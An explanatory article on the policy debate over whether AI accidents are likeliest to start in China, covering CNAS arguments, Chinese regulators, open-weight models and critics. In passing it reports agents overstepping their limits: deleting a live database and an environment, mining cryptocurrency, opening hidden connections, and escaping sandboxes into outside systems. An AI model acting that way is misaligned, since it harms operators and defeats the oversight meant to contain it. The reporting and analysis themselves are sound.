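# Accident risk from Chinese AI development: the argument for international safety cooperation and the case that the risk is overstated

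## What counts as an AI accident, and who builds advanced AI in China

Accident risk from Chinese AI development is the chance that an artificial intelligence system from China will cause serious unintended harm. Policy analysts have disagreed about it since 2023, when Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley argued in the magazine *Foreign Affairs* that an AI catastrophe was most likely to start in China. Some who agree want other governments to negotiate safety measures with Beijing, while others want to restrict Chinese developers or stay ahead of them. Critics of the argument think its supporters underrate how cautious Chinese institutions are and overlook the American companies, which build the most powerful models.

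Most of the disagreement concerns frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) and the agents that run on them. An agent is a system that uses other software to plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little human help.

### Accident, misuse and loss of control

An AI accident occurs when an AI system causes serious harm that neither its developer nor its user intended. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a report led by two Chinese institutes and a Cambridge researcher, describes a mild case. In July 2025, an agent on an online coding platform deleted a company's live business database, although the user had asked it to pause changes to the code.

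Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system. Since April 2025, the FBI has recorded campaigns in which criminals used AI-generated voices to impersonate senior American officials and gain access to people's accounts, secrets or money. This is misuse because the system did what its user wanted. Misuse is harder to distinguish from an accident when a criminal exploits a model that its developer protected poorly. That still counts as misuse, though much of what people say about careless developers also applies to it.

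Statistics on "AI incidents" usually mix accidents with misuse. The OECD's monitor, which gathers press reports automatically, held about 2,700 records of incidents and hazards for 2024 and about 4,600 for 2025, but these include deepfake fraud and false news stories as well as malfunctions. The World Internet Conference report warns that a rise in records does not necessarily mean an equal rise in events.

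Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot easily stop it. It counts as one kind of accident if it causes harm. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) describes a small-scale example from a Chinese team. The researchers, who have ties to the technology company Alibaba, were training an agent named ROME when it tried to mine cryptocurrency without being told to. It also opened a hidden connection from its closed test environment to an outside computer. The team found out from security alarms.

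Many researchers reserve the term for something much worse. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review guided by more than 100 experts, loss of control means that nobody controls the system and that regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This would require a system with the abilities to undermine human control, a tendency to use them that way, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. Experts disagree about how likely this is. Some find human extinction plausible, while others think that AI will never acquire the abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first. According to the report, systems in February 2026 showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at a level that would permit loss of control. In August OpenAI described an incident in which one of its models had got round its controls and affected real infrastructure.

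### How an accident could become catastrophic and cross a border

A catastrophic accident is one that causes very large harm, possibly across borders, such as a long failure of a power grid or a payments system. Some authors set a higher bar. The World Internet Conference defines catastrophic and existential risk as harm that is widespread, hard to reverse and possibly a threat to humanity's survival. A grid failure from which a country recovers within a year would not meet that definition, but it would still be a catastrophe for the country's neighbours.

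Computer networks are the most obvious way for an AI accident to cross a border. In a small example from December 2025, part of Amazon's cloud service went down for 13 hours after engineers let the company's AI coding tool, Kiro, make some changes. The tool reportedly decided to delete and rebuild an environment, and the effects fell mainly on China, according to *Financial Times* reporting summarised in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Amazon disputes much of this, saying that a person had set the access permissions wrongly, that any tool could have done the same, and that the only service affected was one that shows customers their spending. Whoever is right about the cause, the trouble seems to have spread from an American company to customers in China, whereas the debate is usually about accidents spreading from China to other countries.

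AI accidents could also spread through financial markets. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system, found in 2025 that a small number of suppliers provide the chips, cloud services and pretrained models behind generative AI. If many banks rely on the same supplier for core work, a failure there affects all of them at once. AI agents built on the same model may also make the same mistake at the same time, though there is little evidence of this from systems in use.

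AI could also contribute to harm through a pathogen, which can spread without a computer network. Controlled studies suggest that AI systems can give substantially more help with weapons development than the internet alone, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls for larger studies to confirm this. Releasing a pathogen deliberately would be misuse, but it would be an accident if a laboratory designed one with AI's help and then let it escape. Biological risk therefore belongs to both categories, and people often switch between them when arguing about it.

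A developer that discovers a dangerous fault in a model on its own servers can switch the model off. If it has already published the model, it can't switch off the copies that people have downloaded, many of which may be in other countries.

R. David Edelman, a former White House official now at MIT, worries that an accident could come from military use of AI. In the 2026 Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI ‘race’?*, he imagined an incident involving a downed plane or an anti-aircraft system with some AI in it, where no one can explain what happened. Automated systems would leave the US and Chinese governments less time to talk before one of them acted.

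Safety culture, the habits by which an organisation notices, reports and acts on danger, partly determines whether a small failure stays small. Staff may keep quiet about faults that the rules require them to report if they would lose their jobs for reporting them. Amazon, for example, says that its staff review incidents together even when customers noticed nothing, and that a second engineer must now approve access to live systems. Much of the case against China rests on claims about such habits, which are hard for outsiders to check in any country.

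### The developers

More than a dozen Chinese organisations release powerful models, as Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, pointed out at a time when one company was getting most of the attention. They range from start-ups to very large technology companies and research institutes. The names that matter most are these:

- DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou with ties to a hedge fund. Its R1 model of January 2025 caused the largest one-day loss of any company in American stock market history, at the chipmaker Nvidia.
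- Alibaba, an e-commerce and cloud company. Other developers adapt its Qwen models more than anyone else's.
- Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up that makes the Kimi models.
- Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, a start-up that makes the GLM models. In May 2024 it became the first Chinese company to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, an international pledge by developers.
- ByteDance, the company behind TikTok and the Doubao chatbot.
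- Tencent, a games and messaging company.
- Baidu, a search company that makes the Ernie models.
- MiniMax, another of the fast-growing start-ups.
- Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute with state backing and one of the country's most prolific sources of work on AI safety.

The list of developers keeps growing as well-known companies from other parts of the technology industry begin to build their own large models, according to The Information's *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded*. They include the phone maker Xiaomi and the delivery company Meituan. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers choose among hundreds of AI systems, came from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai. Any general statement about how careful "China" is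 with AI therefore has to cover many companies, which may differ from one another.

### The state bodies

Several agencies compete for authority over these companies. *China’s AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) traces how the leading role has passed between them.

- The Cyberspace Administration of China is the Communist Party's main internet regulator. Companies must file public chatbots and similar services with it before launch, and 238 generative AI services did so in 2024.
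- TC260, a standards committee close to the Cyberspace Administration, writes the technical documents that tell companies how to comply.
- The National Development and Reform Commission plans the economy. Since 2023 it has weighed controls on AI against growth.
- The Ministry of Science and Technology led AI policy in the years after 2017 and has since lost ground.
- The Ministry of Foreign Affairs conducts talks with other governments, including those with the United States in Geneva in May 2024.
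- The China AI Safety and Development Association dates from early 2025. It presents itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and the United States, and Singer and Sheehan find its claim to strong government support credible.

### Open-weight models

A model's weights are the billions or trillions of numbers, set during training, that determine its output. The developer of an open-weight model publishes these numbers, so anyone can run or alter the model and no one can recall it. In the Brookings podcast, Edelman compared a closed model to a restaurant and an open one to a recipe. The comparison slightly overstates the openness of open-weight models, since most developers who publish weights keep back the training data and code, which are closest to a recipe. James Landay of Stanford made this objection in Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing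 the race*, saying that open weight is not open source and that users may have no idea what went into the model.

Most leading Chinese developers publish the weights of their best models, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep theirs private and sell access to the models (Takshashila Institution, *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?*, 2026). Moonshot's Kimi K3, published in July 2026, came third in a ranking by the evaluator Artificial Analysis, behind one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI (Xinhua, *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models*, 2026). In November Moonshot published a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) calls it the world's largest open model and cites an industry ministry figure of more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open models.

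Chinese laboratories release their models' weights partly because they are short of chips. American export controls have limited their computing power since 2022, and Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Once the weights are public, other companies can run the model on their own hardware. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at Brookings, told Scientific American that this makes openness more attractive but doesn't fully explain it, and that Moonshot can still sell access to the model itself. Meinhardt and colleagues add that researchers gain standing abroad from an open release, and that when some companies release their models openly, their rivals come under pressure to do the same. Baidu's chief executive prominently defended closed models until the company published the weights of its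 Ernie 4.5 in June 2025.

Official support also encourages open releases. Xi Jinping called for "open source, collaboration and sharing" at a Shanghai conference in 2026, and Xinhua, the state news agency, presents open weights as a way to keep a few companies and nations from monopolising AI. Meinhardt and colleagues caution that this support could end.

Publishing a model matters for accident risk mainly because it cannot be undone. Users can remove the model's safeguards, and the developer can no longer see what they do with it.

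### One word for safety and security

Chinese has a single word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security. English speakers in the field tend to use "AI safety" for preventing accidents and loss of control, and "security" for protecting against spies, hackers and hostile states. Chinese officials also use *anquan* to cover whether what a chatbot writes is politically acceptable.

Chinese policy on AI safety can be hard to interpret because the word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security". In July 2024 the Party's leaders met for the Third Plenum, a gathering that sets economic and social policy for about five years, and resolved, in the official English version, to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". The original uses *anquan*, and translating it as "security" would describe a rather different policy.

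Sheehan (2024), in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, concluded from the sentence's placement that the leaders had large-scale threats to the public in mind. It appears in a passage on public safety, after food and drug safety and biological hazards, and the document deals with AI-generated content elsewhere. Sheehan also reported that an official commentary on the sentence covered jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations, but did not explicitly mention the dangers of frontier models.

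Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group, is more suspicious of such language. He points to an *anquan* standard that the Cyberspace Administration issued in March 2025. It lists 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity. Ten of the 17 companies that had signed a pledge on AI *anquan* three months earlier contributed to the standard, so Colville suspects that *anquan* means much the same thing in the pledge.

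Both readings may be right, since they concern different documents and the Party plainly wants both kinds of *anquan*. The word alone is therefore weak evidence of what a Chinese promise about AI safety covers. Such a promise bears on accidents only if the tests or powers behind it address them.

### Three questions in one dispute

People who argue about China and AI accidents are often answering different questions.

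Judging whether a catastrophic accident is more likely in China than elsewhere requires evidence from both Chinese laboratories and those in other countries, including mishaps at American companies.

Someone could believe that Chinese developers are more careless than others and still think a catastrophic accident by any developer is unlikely, either because models lack the abilities to cause one or because engineers will catch the failures in time.

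People who agree that the danger is high, and highest in China, can still disagree about what other states should do. One may want shared tests and an agreement that states will warn each other of dangerous events, while another may want tighter controls on chips. They disagree about whether Beijing would keep such an agreement, and whether pressure makes a developer that is trying to catch up more or less careful.

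## The case that China is the likeliest place for an AI catastrophe

In May 2023, Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argued in *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* that the danger of an AI accident is greatest in China. They begin with Chernobyl. During the Cold War people mostly feared nuclear weapons, but the era's worst nuclear disaster happened at an obscure power station in Soviet Ukraine. The reactor had a flawed design, its operators made a series of mistakes, and the authorities handled the emergency badly. Drexel and Kelley think engineers could similarly cause an AI disaster by accident while governments worry about an arms race.

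Only some of the argument's five premises are specific to China. A premise about autocracies applies to other autocracies too, and a premise about those trailing in a race would stop applying to China if it took the lead.

| Premise | Whom it concerns | What it makes likelier |
|---|---|---|
| AI can cause a disaster without being superintelligent | Every developer | Serious accidents anywhere |
| The public and the industry accept more technological risk | China | An accident starting |
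| Censorship stops a country learning from disasters | Autocracies that censor the news | An accident starting, and similar ones following |
| A challenger takes more risks than a leader | Any follower in a race | An accident starting |
| Officials hide bad news from their superiors | Autocracies | An accident growing into a catastrophe |

### Disasters without superintelligence

Drexel and Kelley set aside the fear that a superhuman AI might one day threaten humanity's existence. They think much weaker systems could help create pathogens or disrupt power grids and oil pipelines, and they give three precedents. In 2010, trading algorithms briefly wiped a trillion dollars off the stock market in a few minutes. In 2022, drug researchers used AI to come up with 40,000 potential biochemical weapons in under six hours. In 2017, NotPetya, a Russian cyberattack on Ukraine, spread to computers around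 the world.

Of these, only the flash crash was an accident caused by automated decisions. The drug researchers were looking for toxic compounds when they found them, and NotPetya was a deliberate attack that didn't involve AI, though NotPetya is still a fair precedent for software spreading much further than its makers wanted.

Drexel was more guarded about the timing a year later. In CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), he and Caleb Withers wrote that deep-learning systems did not yet obviously change the risk of catastrophe in any one field, though some serious risks might arrive soon. The incidents with AI agents in 2025 and 2026 have made the premise easier to accept, but several of those agents were American, and the premise is not specific to China.

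### Attitudes to technological risk

Drexel and Kelley's evidence about public attitudes comes from a survey by the polling company Ipsos, *Global Opinions and Expectations about Artificial Intelligence* (2022). They report that nearly four out of five Chinese people believe AI's benefits outweigh its risks, compared with 35% of Americans. China's figure in the survey was 78%, the highest of 28 countries, and the United States was close to the bottom.

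The question was milder than the summary suggests. Ipsos asked whether people agreed that "products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks". Someone might agree because a translation app is useful and still want strict rules for the most powerful models. Ipsos also ran the survey in November and December 2021, about a year before ChatGPT came out, so few respondents could have had today's systems in mind.

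On a more relevant question in the same survey, only 30% of Chinese respondents said that AI products made them nervous, compared with 52% of Americans. That is consistent with Drexel and Kelley's account, but the figure for Japan was even lower, at 20%, and few people would call Japan careless about industrial safety. Consumers' lack of worry about AI is evidence that the industry is careless only if the two are connected.

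The sample is a smaller problem. Ipsos surveyed people online, and it warns that its Chinese respondents tended to be more urban, educated or affluent than the population. Across all 28 countries, 59% of highly educated people saw more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 45% of the least educated. The sample probably raised the Chinese figure somewhat, but it can't explain a gap of 43 percentage points.

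To describe attitudes in the AI industry, Drexel and Kelley rely on statements by prominent people. Kai-Fu Lee, a Chinese technology executive, wrote approvingly that his government would accept AI risks that would "scare away risk-sensitive American politicians". For the United States, they cite Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer who left Google to warn about AI, and surveys in which engineers at American laboratories seem at least as worried about safety as the public. They cite no survey of Chinese engineers, whose attitudes would affect accident risk far more directly than those of consumers.

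Kelley later made clear that the survey was meant only as minor evidence. In Webster's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, she said that optimism alone doesn't necessarily make China more dangerous. She was worried about the causes of the optimism, including a loose safety culture and a long habit of hiding disasters from the public. If she is right, the premise about attitudes depends largely on the one about censorship.

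More recent reporting suggests that Chinese calm has a different source, confidence in the state more than in the technology. According to The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by simply switching it off, blacking out the internet and rounding up the people responsible. This confidence could still make officials complacent, because a government can only switch off a system that is within its reach, and only if it learns of the problem in time.

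### "Disaster amnesia"

The most original part of the article explains why China might fail to learn from accidents. In the United States, Drexel and Kelley argue, a disaster gets heavy news coverage, the public becomes angry, and legislators or regulators tighten the rules. Their example is a train carrying toxic chemicals that derailed in Ohio in February 2023. Within months, legislators were working on new safety rules.

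In China, censors interrupt this process early. If people don't hear about an accident, or hear a false death toll, they can't demand changes, and the government has less need to make any. Business owners who seldom have to answer for mistakes then take less care. Drexel and Kelley call the result "disaster amnesia", and they think it also explains the optimism, because people who rarely hear of a new technology going wrong have little reason to distrust it.

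They accept that some scandals become public. Toxic toothpaste in 2007, poisoned infant formula in 2008 and a collision of high-speed trains near Wenzhou in 2011 all caused an outcry. They say the government responded by punishing scapegoats and announcing reforms that had limited effect, and that at Wenzhou it buried the wreckage. They expect even fewer scandals to come out now because Xi Jinping has tightened control of the media. The premise depends heavily on whether the earlier scandals changed as little as they claim.

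Their example from advanced technology is He Jiankui, the scientist who announced in 2018 that he had made the first gene-edited babies. They say he was praised in China at first, and that the government turned against him only after an international outcry. He went to prison and later resumed research. By this account, some correction did happen, but the pressure for it came from abroad, where Chinese censors have no control. AI might attract similar pressure, since people all over the world run Chinese models and can publish what goes wrong.

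Kelley expects the amnesia to last. She told Webster that Americans had once been just as hopeful about technology but had changed their minds after hard lessons. Since the Chinese media don't report such lessons, she saw no similar change coming soon.

The Ipsos survey gives this explanation little support. If censorship were the main cause of optimism about AI, countries with freer reporting of disasters should be noticeably less optimistic, but 71% of Indians and 70% of Peruvians also saw more benefits than drawbacks. Ipsos' *Opinions about AI vary depending on countries’ level of economic development* (2022) links optimism to economic development instead. People in fast-growing countries may have seen technology improve their lives. Drexel and Kelley themselves say similarly that people in China learned from the country's rise from poverty to equate scientific research with national progress.

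Censorship may still weaken safety rules, but the polling can't establish that, so the evidence has to come from what happened after particular accidents. Censorship may also affect AI engineers less than the public, because engineers can learn from foreign incidents that Chinese newspapers don't report.

### The challenger in a race

People who study AI competition have long feared that rivals will cut corners on safety to keep up with each other. Drexel and Kelley add that in a race between major powers, the challenger is often willing to gamble to catch up, while the established power has a position to protect. China aims to become the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030, and its government spends tens of billions of dollars a year on the sector, according to Drexel and Kelley.

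The article's historical examples don't quite fit its general rule that challengers take more risks. The Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's attempt to industrialise at great speed, led to a famine in which an estimated 30 million people died. The one-child policy of 1979 led to forced abortions and a large surplus of men. Both were disastrous state campaigns, but the one-child policy was hardly an attempt to overtake a rival. The commercial satellite business is a better example, because China was rushing into a new market when one of its rockets hit a town in 1996 and killed an unknown number of people. The article offers no case of another country taking more risks because it was behind, so the general rule is an assumption.

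A 2026 remark by Eric Xu, rotating chairman of the technology company Huawei, comes closer to supporting the premise. Xu wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the kind of risk that American companies were debating. He said Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" before they could "also feel the risks". In *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Thorbecke (2026) quotes him as a sign of how unhelpful the debate has become, and notes that he also acknowledged a need for balance. If other executives think the same way, they see safety as a problem for later because their companies are behind.

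This premise would apply just as well to an American start-up trying to catch OpenAI. It also gets weaker as the capability gap closes, unless Chinese companies keep the habits they formed while they were behind.

### Officials who hide bad news

One premise is that officials hide bad news once something has gone wrong. A local official who reports a problem may lose his job, so he keeps quiet and hopes to fix it. His superiors don't know they need to act, so the problem grows, and admitting it becomes more dangerous for everyone who kept quiet. Drexel and Kelley think a bad harvest grew into the Great Leap famine this way, as officials covered up the early signs.

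They find the same behaviour in three later health crises:

- In the 1990s at least a million people caught HIV from selling blood or receiving contaminated transfusions. Local officials suppressed early reports for years, and many of them were later promoted.
- The government concealed the SARS outbreak of 2002 for about four months. The virus infected more than 8,000 people around the world and killed 774.
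- In the COVID-19 pandemic, weeks passed between the first recorded case in Wuhan in December 2019 and the government's acknowledgement on 20 January 2020 that the virus could spread between people. Seven million people had left the city by then.

China's response to COVID-19 after SARS is the most damaging part of this record. China had spent $850 million on public health systems meant to prevent another cover-up, but Drexel and Kelley say it handled COVID-19 in a similar way to SARS. If they are right, new rules and agencies may not help much when the people who have to use them still fear reporting bad news.

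It is less clear how well the lesson applies to AI. A company would normally notice a failing model before any local official did, and it might hide the failure from the regulator, though companies in other countries have reasons to do that too. A market crash may be over before anyone could report it, so an official's fear of reporting it would make little difference. A pathogen leak or an agent that has quietly copied itself to other computers would leave more time to respond, so silence would do more harm. Kelley thinks people in China who saw such a problem would be reluctant to speak up, because whistleblowers have essentially no protection and seldom manage to raise public awareness.

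Drexel and Withers count an event as catastrophic if it requires the highest level of state response and its effects are unmanageable or mismanaged at first. By that standard, a state that handles emergencies badly will have more catastrophes than a competent one, even if both have the same number of accidents. How well a state handles emergencies therefore matters more to their argument than it may seem to.

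### Two objections and a concession

Drexel and Kelley anticipate two objections, one of which is that the Chinese government has been more willing than others to regulate AI. They reply that much of its AI law only aims to keep companies obedient to the state and able to compete with Western rivals, and to suppress information that threatens the regime. This is a reasonable answer to anyone who simply counts regulations, but it doesn't address the parts of the law that have other aims, which their word "much" allows for.

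The other objection is that China trails the United States, so American companies will build the riskiest systems first. Drexel and Kelley reply that a follower doesn't need to invent a dangerous model, because it can steal or copy one, remove the safety features, or combine existing models in ways that produce unexpected abilities. They mention researchers who combined models to plan and carry out chemical experiments. They add that China's technology industry is especially good at adapting other people's inventions.

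The second reply no longer depends on stolen American models, because by 2026 Chinese developers were publishing models close to the frontier themselves. But an accident involving one of these open-weight models could start in a country with none of the political features that Drexel and Kelley describe.

They concede that China's AI drive had not yet produced a crisis and that an AI disaster could strike anywhere. The United States "confronts a high risk of costly failures" because it leads in developing new capabilities. But they still see the most acute danger in authoritarian states, which are more likely to make an initial mistake worse. Most accidents could therefore begin in the United States while the worst one happens in China. Whether China is the likeliest place for a catastrophe depends on whether its disadvantage in handling crises outweighs the greater risk of accidents in the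 United States, and they don't estimate either.

### Zhang on lenient regulation and late warnings

Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar then at the University of Hong Kong, came to a similar concern by studying why China passes AI laws. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), she argues that these laws do more to encourage the industry than to protect the public.

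She first argues that the Chinese government has little reason to restrain AI companies, because it not only makes AI policy but also invests in the companies, supplies them and buys their products. American controls on chip exports have made it even more eager for them to succeed. The economy also slumped in 2023, soon after a crackdown on technology companies had scared off investors, and AI had not yet caused the kind of harm that threatens political stability.

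Under these conditions, Zhang says, the laws work mainly as signals. China's Interim Measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, looked strict because they made China the only country to require companies to get a licence before launching such a service. But the internet regulator licensed 11 companies within about two weeks, and by the end of the year lawyers told Zhang that many companies now only had to register their security assessments. She also found no case where the authorities had used the new laws to hold a Chinese AI company accountable for an infringement. Companies and local governments could see from this lenient treatment that Beijing wanted growth.

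Her chapter on risk and cooperation traces how this leniency could end in disaster:

1. Beijing mobilises the "whole of society" behind AI without necessarily taking effective precautions. Pressure from the top can distort regulators' professional judgement and weaken local authorities.
2. Much of the activity escapes review. The Interim Measures leave out research, internal use and products sold to other businesses. Robin Li, the founder of Baidu, said in January 2024 that China had more than 230 large language models, of which only about 40 had approval.
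3. The official security assessments look mainly at whether a model produces forbidden content. Ethics reviews are supposed to cover more, but universities and companies largely carry them out on themselves.
4. Companies compete so hard that they give safety a lower priority. Zhang cites findings by Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, that some leading Chinese models had not undergone rigorous tests for dangerous capabilities.
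5. News of harm travels slowly up a long hierarchy. In a summary of the paper, Zhang warns that by the time top policymakers see the full impact, it could be too late to reverse it.
6. The leaders then act forcefully, but the delay has made the damage very costly or impossible to undo. Zhang sees this pattern in China's handling of COVID-19, the energy shortage of 2021, the property market and the falling birth rate.

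The claim about untested models was the weakest part of the case for accident risk, at least in 2024. Those models were roughly as capable as GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and could not have done much damage however little their developers tested them. The finding mattered as a warning that poor testing habits might persist as the models improved. Some of the gap between 230 models and 40 approvals may also come from companies that never offered their models to the public and so needed no approval. The gap measures how many models went unreviewed and is weak evidence of how dangerous they were.

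Zhang's explanation could go out of date sooner than Drexel and Kelley's because it relies on incentives, while theirs relies on culture and a political system, which change slowly. The incentives could change within months if the economy recovered or an AI accident caused unrest. The government that was lenient in 2023 had cracked down quickly on its technology companies between 2020 and 2022. Zhang's argument therefore needs checking against current rules far more often than theirs does.

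She cites Drexel and Kelley's alarm and agrees that the risk deserves the world's attention, but she doesn't say that an accident is likelier in China than in America. She describes the United States as having no comprehensive AI law and very little enforcement, with private lawsuits providing much of the restraint on companies. The causes she names for the risk in China are of different kinds. A hierarchy that passes news up too slowly is typical of autocracies, the pressure from chip controls comes from trailing in AI while under sanctions, and the slump was particular to China. She favours more cooperation and fewer chip controls, whereas Drexel and Kelley wanted to restrict what China can obtain.

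### Drexel on safety culture

Drexel has held the same conclusion since 2023 but has changed some of his reasons. *Catalyzing Crisis* described "the outsized likelihood of AI catastrophes originating from China" and attributed this to the Party's push to speed up AI, its record of mishandling crises and its censorship of accidents. Public optimism was no longer among the main reasons, which is an improvement because the Ipsos figures could prove so little.

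In CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), Drexel considered three ways China and the United States influence catastrophic risk: diplomatic agreements, meetings between companies, and each country's domestic safety culture. He judged that China's "deficient safety culture, despite the government's regulations, is likely the greatest risk vector". In 2023, he and Kelley had answered the point about regulation by questioning the rules' purpose. In the 2025 paper, he could accept that the rules exist and still say that the people building the systems aren't careful enough.

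He also worried that China's more dangerous approach to safety would spread if developing countries adopted Chinese AI. This was one reason he wanted the United States to outcompete China instead of relying on safety agreements.

The focus on culture makes the argument harder to prove, and also harder to refute, since a critic can no longer just point to a new law. Testing it would mean finding out whether Chinese developers delay a release after a bad test result, and whether engineers who report faults suffer for it. The same information would be needed about American companies, because "deficient" could mean worse than American practice, which would make China the likeliest place for a catastrophe, or merely worse than the technology requires, which would not.

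### Newer statements of the case

In October 2026, Catherine Thorbecke, a technology columnist at Bloomberg, made a similar argument that doesn't rely on most of Drexel and Kelley's premises. China has nearly 1,000 large language models, and its industry has put significantly more resources into agents than Silicon Valley has. Thorbecke argues that if agents are inherently riskier than chatbots and Chinese models are only months behind, Chinese systems will probably eventually misbehave in more worrying ways. This argument would apply even if China had no censorship.

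Kelley has some early evidence. Frontier Security, an American company, found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had exploited a loophole in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, during a cybersecurity test. A recent DeepSeek paper, co-written by the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, warns that agents can behave in an "untrustworthy" way. Kelley argued in 2023 that few people in China were speaking out about AI's dangers and that their influence was unclear. The paper counts against that point, because the head of one of the country's best-known laboratories is now speaking out.

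However, an American incident prompted Thorbecke's column. In July 2026, one of OpenAI's agents escaped the environment where OpenAI was evaluating it and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Her figure of nearly 1,000 models is also weak evidence about catastrophic accidents, because most of those models are presumably far from the frontier. She predicts more "concerning behavior", which is much less serious than a catastrophe.

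Thorbecke cites Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who has argued that many Westerners underestimate how far along China is in building AI that improves itself, partly because Chinese researchers describe the work in different terms. If so, foreign governments could be surprised by a kind of accident in China that they expected only from American laboratories.

In a broader account of the danger from Chinese AI, published in June 2026, CNAS (2026) described two ways it could harm the United States: the Party could use AI systems directly, or Chinese models could spread so widely that other countries came to depend on them. CNAS advised looking at what Chinese systems can do, and not just at how far behind they are, which would also suit the accident argument. But espionage and political leverage are not accidents, so evidence of them doesn't show that Chinese developers are careless.

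People often simplify the case in everyday argument. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, remarks that people often see China itself as the AI safety threat. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, a podcast episode made after its host's visit that July, describes people objecting to proposed safety rules for American companies on the grounds that China doesn't care about safety and will never slow down. The host rejects that claim, and Drexel and Kelley didn't make it either. They wanted American companies and the American government to do more about AI safety at home.

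## The case that this overstates the risk

People who say the danger from Chinese AI is exaggerated may be making either a strong claim or a weak one. The strong claim is that a catastrophic accident in China is unlikely. The weak claim is that it is no more likely than one in the United States, though both might be quite likely. Evidence for one claim often doesn't support the other. For example, a long list of American failures supports the weak claim but doesn't show that Chinese developers are careful.

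Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, a podcast interview with Brian Tse, the chief executive of Concordia AI, is a good example of the weak form. The host concludes that China's rules for testing consumer products before launch are stronger than any American requirement, though "roughly on par" with what the leading American companies already do. He also mentions that China refused to buy Nvidia's H20 chips after the Trump administration made them available, which doesn't fit the view that China is racing ahead at any cost. He grants that China could still have a hidden agenda. A bigger gap is that he compares Chinese rules with American practice, which leaves open how well Chinese companies actually test their models.

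Some views from inside China are closer to the strong form. Some people there are confident that Beijing could switch off a rogue system, and Eric Xu doubts that Chinese AI is advanced enough to pose such risks. Xu's reason will no longer hold if Chinese developers catch up, as he wants them to.

Most of these critics are objecting to the looser belief that China doesn't care about AI safety, rather than answering Drexel and Kelley directly. Some of them only imply this criticism, and others infer it from their work.

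### The Party's interest in control

China's ruling party worries about any organisation it doesn't control, so it should also worry about software it can't control. Even people who distrust Beijing can believe in this motive, because it doesn't require goodwill towards foreigners. Thorbecke comes close to this argument when she writes that Xi's "self-interest in maintaining order" leaves a narrowing window for cooperation on AI risk. But she doesn't conclude that accidents are unlikely, and in the same column she predicts trouble from Chinese agents.

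The Party certainly sees AI as a threat, but often because of misuse rather than accidents. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on 13 September 2026 warning that AI could be an immediate risk to the Party's grip on power, according to The News International's *China’s spy chief reveals growing fears over AI’s impact on communist party* (2026). His top concern was that deepfakes, influence operations and "cognitive warfare" would ruin social stability, and his second was cyberattacks that harvest sensitive information. He didn't mention human extinction, as The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) points out. Nearly all of these concerns are about misuse, which a state could guard against thoroughly while its own laboratories remained careless.

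The word "control" causes similar confusion. For years, senior leaders called for "controllable" AI, and Sheehan concluded from the context that they mainly meant China's sovereign control over the technology. A model could be fully Chinese, obey every censorship rule and still do something its developer never intended.

China's internet regulator has been more specific about accidents. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces how its language developed:

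- In September 2024, a safety framework written under the regulator's guidance said that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control.
- In September 2025, an expanded version added that AI's intelligence might make a sudden, unexpectedly large leap first. A later expert commentary on the regulator's website explained that a new principle in the framework was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

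A third version, in September 2026, warned that AI had shown a "self-accelerating trend". In November, *Qiushi*, the Party's journal of theory, went further and wrote that AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post (jacquesthibs, 2026), reports that Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The post adds that some may read the article as the journal's own view, and that the article doesn't call for slowing down.

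These texts are strong evidence that the Chinese state has thought about losing control of AI. Drexel and Kelley still have a good answer, because the Party had just as much reason to fear an epidemic, and officials hid the early signs of both SARS and COVID-19 even though each threatened public order. The Soviet party also prized control, and the Chernobyl accident happened under its rule. If the people closest to a fault are afraid to report it, their leaders' fear of losing control may only make them more afraid.

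A critic could reply that AI should be easier to monitor than public health, because there are few frontier developers and the state knows who they are. That is plausible for a failure inside a large company, but less so once thousands of businesses run agents built on open-weight models.

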